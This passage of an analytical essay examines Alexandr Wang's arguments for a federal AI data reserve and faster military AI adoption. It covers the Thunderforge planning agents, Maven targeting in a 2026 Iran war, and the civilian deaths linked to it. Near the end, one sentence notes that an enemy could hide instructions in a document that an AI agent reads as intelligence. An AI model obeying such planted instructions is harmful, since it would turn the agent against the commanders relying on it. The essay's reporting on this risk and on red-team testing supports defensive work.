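Scale AI had an especially direct commercial interest here, since preparing every federal record for AI would be an enormous job and few companies were better placed to win the contracts. Wang's own interest changed within weeks of his June talk, when Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired him as Meta's chief AI officer, which moved him from selling data to building models that require it. The deal also suggests that private money is available for commercial training data, though Meta was paying partly for Wang himself.

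Others with less to gain support parts of the plan. At a hearing recorded in *Transcript* (Iyer, 2025), the Democratic congressman Scott Peters agreed that American data was "ridiculously unmanaged and uncoordinated" and recalled the trouble this had caused during the COVID pandemic. The commission's staff want Congress to consider making federal agencies list and value their data within six months. These are arguments for managing data better, and they would hold even without a race with China.

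Wang claimed more broadly that the country that wins on data "will almost certainly win the AI race". This is hard to reconcile with his view that China was already ahead on data, since it would make China the favourite despite America's large lead in compute. Three weeks later at CSIS, he more defensibly called the race a "three-variable equation". The success of Chinese companies with far less compute supports that view, but it does not show that data made up the difference. Better algorithms or distillation could have done so. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told the April hearing that there was "lots of evidence" of Chinese distillation, though he added that nobody really knew.

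Compute may also be the tighter limit because developers can use it to make data. A model can attempt a mathematics problem a thousand times while a program checks the answers, and the developer then trains it on the successful attempts. DeepSeek relied heavily on automatically checked problems to train R1. Wang was sceptical of generated data in 2024 and told Schneider that it gave a "one-time bump", perhaps tripling a developer's data before becoming repetitive. He was more hopeful about artificial environments in which models learn by trial and error, but said that human experts would have to build them.

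His doubts look too strong for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. They are more persuasive for work where people can learn the right answer only from experience. No program can tell from a mechanic's note whether a pump is about to fail, but the Army has records of which pumps failed. Automatic checking therefore weakens the case for paying people to write out solutions to mathematics problems, but leaves the case for government records mostly intact.

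Wang answered the privacy objection least fully. At the hearing Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said that companies had trained AI on huge amounts of Americans' personal information without their consent, and he wanted a law to limit what anyone could collect, use and share. When the Republican Neal Dunn asked whether a national privacy standard would help, Wang said only that he wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws before the chairman cut him off because time had run out. Wang attributed part of China's lead to its looser attitude to privacy, but he told Congress that America should not copy China's system. He therefore needed another way for America to catch up, and the reserve would provide one only if people trusted it with their records.

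A central store would also be an obvious target for spies, especially if national security data went in first. Wang knew how easily such material can leak, and told Schneider about a recently arrested Google engineer who had pasted secret code into a notes app, saved it as a PDF and walked out. Strict access rules and separate stores for classified files would reduce the danger, but they would also prevent some of the easy sharing that Wang wanted.

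### What Congress has taken up

Two 2026 bills resemble one part of Wang's proposal. A Senate bill from Republican Ted Budd and Democrat Andy Kim would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for making government data ready for AI, and a White House office would then make sure agencies follow them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government to Ready Data for AI Firms in Bipartisan Senate Bill* (2026). The guidelines would have to address privacy and intellectual property, according to the unofficial summary on congress.wiki (2026). The House version, U.S. Congress' *AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act* (2026), followed in June, and its guidelines would be voluntary.

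Both bills concern open government data, which agencies already publish or may publish. They would make it easier for companies to train on public records, a use that Wang had left vague. But neither would cover the military and intelligence files that he wanted to put in the reserve first.

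## Wang's argument for faster use of AI in national security

When Booker asked the 2024 panel which regulation the country needed, Wang replied that defence had the opposite problem, "not enough use of AI". He argued that China and Russia were quickly putting new technology into every part of their forces, while process and bureaucracy slowed the Pentagon. He thought the United States would lose its military edge if this continued, and that worried him more than a lack of regulation.

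Wang's answer lasted about a minute and a half and contained no figures. He had made the case at more length in his December 2023 *Written Statement* for a Senate forum on AI and national security, and he returned to it at CSIS in May 2025.

### The evidence for underuse

Wang never showed that rivals adopt AI faster. He told the Senate that in 2020 China had spent ten times as much as the United States on military AI "proportionally", a word he did not explain. His figures for all government spending on AI in 2023 were $14.75 billion for China and $5.5 billion for the American budget request, a ratio of less than three to one. He also said that Chinese teams had taken four of the top five places in a contest to detect objects in aerial images, but in his footnote he cited COCO, a benchmark of photographs of everyday scenes. Either contest would measure research, and a country can do excellent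 AI research while its army barely uses the technology.

At CSIS he offered more relevant evidence, saying that the Chinese military had signed over 81 contracts with AI companies the year before. *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), which Scale AI published after Wang had left, instead gives 81 as the number of projects that put language models into Chinese government applications in the first half of 2024. If both figures come from the same count, Wang presented government projects in general as military ones. He offered no evidence about Russia, and the paper credits Ukraine with fielding new technology far faster than Russia could counter it.

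Wang had much better evidence that the Pentagon is slow. Its budget process starts about 18 months before the president publishes a request, so ChatGPT came out too late for the 2024 request to include money specifically for large language models. At CSIS he said that a start-up can use whatever software it likes, while a Pentagon team has to fight over each component. Scale AI wrote in 2026 that a successful pilot still needed two years or more to become a programme of record, meaning one with its own long-term funding.

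Wang cited the war in Ukraine and the advantage China might have in wargames to link slow adoption to military weakness, and at CSIS he added his argument about feedback loops. Those loops should work well for a system that analysts use every day but less well for war plans, because forces rarely carry out their plans and so seldom learn whether they were good. Scale AI recommends testing planning staffs that use AI agents against staffs that do not, and the results would be better evidence than any Wang offered.

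Wang also estimated only one of the two risks he compared, that of using AI too little. Concluding that this is the greater danger requires some idea of the harm that using it too much would do.

### Which uses he had in mind

Errors do much more harm in some uses of AI than in others. Wang's best example is image analysis. He cited an estimate by the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that the agency would need more than eight million analysts by 2027 to process all its imagery. It will not hire that many, so it must either use AI or leave most of the images unseen. A person can also check what the software flags, if there is time.

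Wang said little about logistics, though there is a good case for adopting AI quickly there too. A bad forecast of spare parts may ground some aircraft, but the staff will notice the shortage and order more. The case is weaker for planning because a flawed plan can do enormous damage, although officers normally have a chance to reject it.

Wang did not explicitly ask for autonomous weapons. In his Senate statement, he listed autonomous vehicles among Scale AI's defence projects and warned about China's underwater and aerial ones. At CSIS, he wanted the Pentagon to consider what "agentic warfare", in which AI agents take over much of a military staff's work, could do for "lethality, or deterrence". Speed matters most with weapons, because no human can react in time to some missiles, but an error may kill people before anyone notices it. Scale AI's proposal is much more careful than Wang's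 answer to Booker. It suggests giving machines more freedom where an action is urgent, tightly limited or reversible, and keeping direct human decisions for individual targeting and urban combat, even if that is slower.

### Thunderforge

Wang's main example at CSIS was Thunderforge, a system for planning military operations. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead the project in March 2025. Microsoft supplies language models and the weapons company Anduril supplies data-sharing software, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). The first users are the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

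A plan for a whole theatre of war can take two years to write and ends up in a binder. Simulations could show whether it would work, but they need specialists and can take days, so staffs often drop them first in a crisis. Thunderforge should let ordinary planners run them. By Scale AI's account, the design works roughly like this:

1. A planner types a request in plain English, for example for ways to keep an island base supplied during a blockade.
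2. AI agents search the command's data and draft several courses of action.
3. Other agents run the drafts through military simulators. One of these, SAFE-SiM, models operations from the sea floor to space.
4. The agents analyse the results, change some of the assumptions and run the simulations again.
5. Planners pick the best options for the commander, who decides.

Scale AI promised that its tools would be "always under human oversight". DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) quotes the Pentagon's original request for proposals, which called for "maintaining rigor and human judgment". But according to an extract from IEEE Spectrum in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, Dan Tadross, who runs Scale AI's government business, wants planners to move from being "in the loop", managing each process, to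 being "on the loop", judging the options it produces. Commanders would still make the final choice, but the agents would have a large part in deciding which options they choose from.

The Indo-Pacific command tried some of the tools in June 2025 during Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. An official said in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) that the command had never used such tools in the exercise before. Bryce Goodman, who leads the project for the Defense Innovation Unit, admitted to IEEE Spectrum that a language model might produce a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia.

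Scale AI tests four layers of such a system: the data, the underlying models, how the agents interact, and the human oversight. Its staff also attack the system to find weaknesses. In describing this testing, the company gives no scores or error rates and concedes that standard measures of AI reliability "remain immature". Tests were still under way at both commands in January 2026.

A simulator should catch an error like the ship in the desert, but it is much less likely to catch a plan that wins the battle but fails to achieve the war's political aim. An article in Military Strategy Magazine, drawing on experiments at the US Army War College, expresses doubt that language models alone are suitable for operational and strategic planning in the near term.

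### Testing, and the dispute over "dual-use"

Wang did have a regulation to offer Booker, as he had asked Congress about five months before the panel to require the Pentagon to test AI systems before deployment, with stricter tests for riskier uses. At CSIS he placed himself "somewhere in the middle" between people who would never trust AI and people who would put it everywhere. He wanted large-scale tests in simulated situations, followed by monitoring in real use, because every system is eventually used in conditions its testers did not foresee.

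A 2020 Pentagon trial described by Scale AI supports this position well, because testing made it possible to use an unreliable system safely. Software that watched the perimeter of military sites spotted intruders at least as well as guards did in bright daylight and full darkness, but poorly at dawn and dusk. The testers therefore advised halving the number of guards by day and night and using full staffing at dawn and dusk, perhaps with the software off.

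Clark took a similar position on the panel, but he put more emphasis on measuring results once departments had begun to "aggressively field experimental technology".

In his Senate statement, Wang had worried that China's strength in computer vision would carry over into "dual-use" technologies such as drones and autonomous vehicles. Ng wanted to replace that term with "multi-use". The choice matters for policy because a government that thinks of AI as it does of rockets will want to control the technology itself. If AI is more like electricity, as Ng argued, the rules should depend on the use, with strict rules for a targeting system and hardly any for a payroll assistant. Wang's risk-based testing follows the same principle, so he and Ng agreed more than their terms suggest.

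The comparison with electricity is flawed, however, because developers train models to refuse some requests, and those refusals carry over into every application built on the model. The Pentagon evidently cares about this. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that it sought an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon also writes many of the rules for its own applications, so Ng's approach would depend heavily on its willingness to restrain itself.

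### Los Alamos and the people who left

Wang explained at CSIS why he took military work when much of the industry avoided it. He grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where his parents were physicists at the laboratory that had built the atomic bomb. He believed the Manhattan Project did much to bring about the American-led peace that followed, and he felt "a moral imperative" to apply AI to national security. A trip to China strengthened that view. He said every AI company he visited there was working on facial recognition and surveillance, and that they were very good at it.

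Investors and employees were sceptical, and some employees left. Combs writes in *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang describes 'moral imperative' for his company to work* that they feared the stigma of military work, but in the CSIS transcript Wang did not say why they left. In 2018, Google had pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for finding targets with AI. Allen thought at the time that this was a mistake, and Wang took the later change of mood as proof that "over time rationality prevails".

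That is unfair to the people who resigned. Someone can accept that military AI works and that the country needs it, and still not want to build it. The atomic bomb is also an awkward precedent for Wang's argument, because the United States has not used one in war since 1945, and he wants the armed forces to use AI as widely as they can.

### Military AI in 2026

The Pentagon has changed a great deal since Wang's complaint. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The system combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors to identify possible targets. It became a programme of record in March and supported almost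 all of 13,500 American strikes, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

Office use of AI at the Pentagon has also spread. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on a Pentagon-wide portal in August, Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. By September the department was deploying frontier models adapted for military work, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

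This speed did not win the war. In July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets, yet Iran was still fighting in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Wang could answer that Iran is no match for American forces and that slow adoption would hurt the United States far more against China. That may be true, but the war is evidence that adopting AI quickly does not by itself produce the strategic advantage he expects.

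On the first day a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. UN and Iranian officials had earlier put it at 168 or more, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside the compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. Press reports blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell how much the software contributed. A planner working by hand could have made the same mistake from an old map, but would have had fewer targets to check that day.

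Accountability was already a problem with Maven years earlier. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, its software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the strike killed two farm workers and took the right arm of a third, Barakat. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi found that civilian harm rose during Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that Maven reduced it. This does not prove that AI caused the rise, because the number of strikes and the rules for them can change at the same time.

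Scale AI answers that humans will "own the risk". They can do so only if they have time to examine what the machine proposes, and Feldstein says that operators' time for review is now "exceedingly small". Testing beforehand helps, but an enemy will look for failures that the testers missed. The company itself says that an enemy could hide instructions in a document that an AI agent reads as intelligence.

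Competition makes careful testing harder, because officials can see at once that a rival has deployed a system but may not learn until a war whether their own works. Chinese planners can read Hegseth's strategy as a reason to hurry, much as Wang reads Chinese contracts. A race still doesn't justify skipping tests, since a system that fails in battle is useless.

Suppliers add to the pressure for faster use. In 2023 Wang asked Congress for $500 million to prepare government data, $100 million for testing, and $200 million for each military service to deploy AI. Scale AI sold services in all three areas. The request for testing money counts in his favour, since he could have asked only for more purchases, but he wanted at least twice as much for deployment.

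The public was increasingly worried about the use of AI in Iran by the time the Hill and Valley Forum met on 24 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley's DC Summit Shadowed by AI Concerns, War in Iran* (2026). Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, still said on stage, "We're playing catch-up here," Munis (2026) reported in *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy*. He also warned against giving Silicon Valley a "blank check".

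Wang's complaint is out of date for targeting. It still partly applies to planning, where Thunderforge was a prototype nearly a year after the award, and to preventing civilian deaths. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent it, "so they don't get them".
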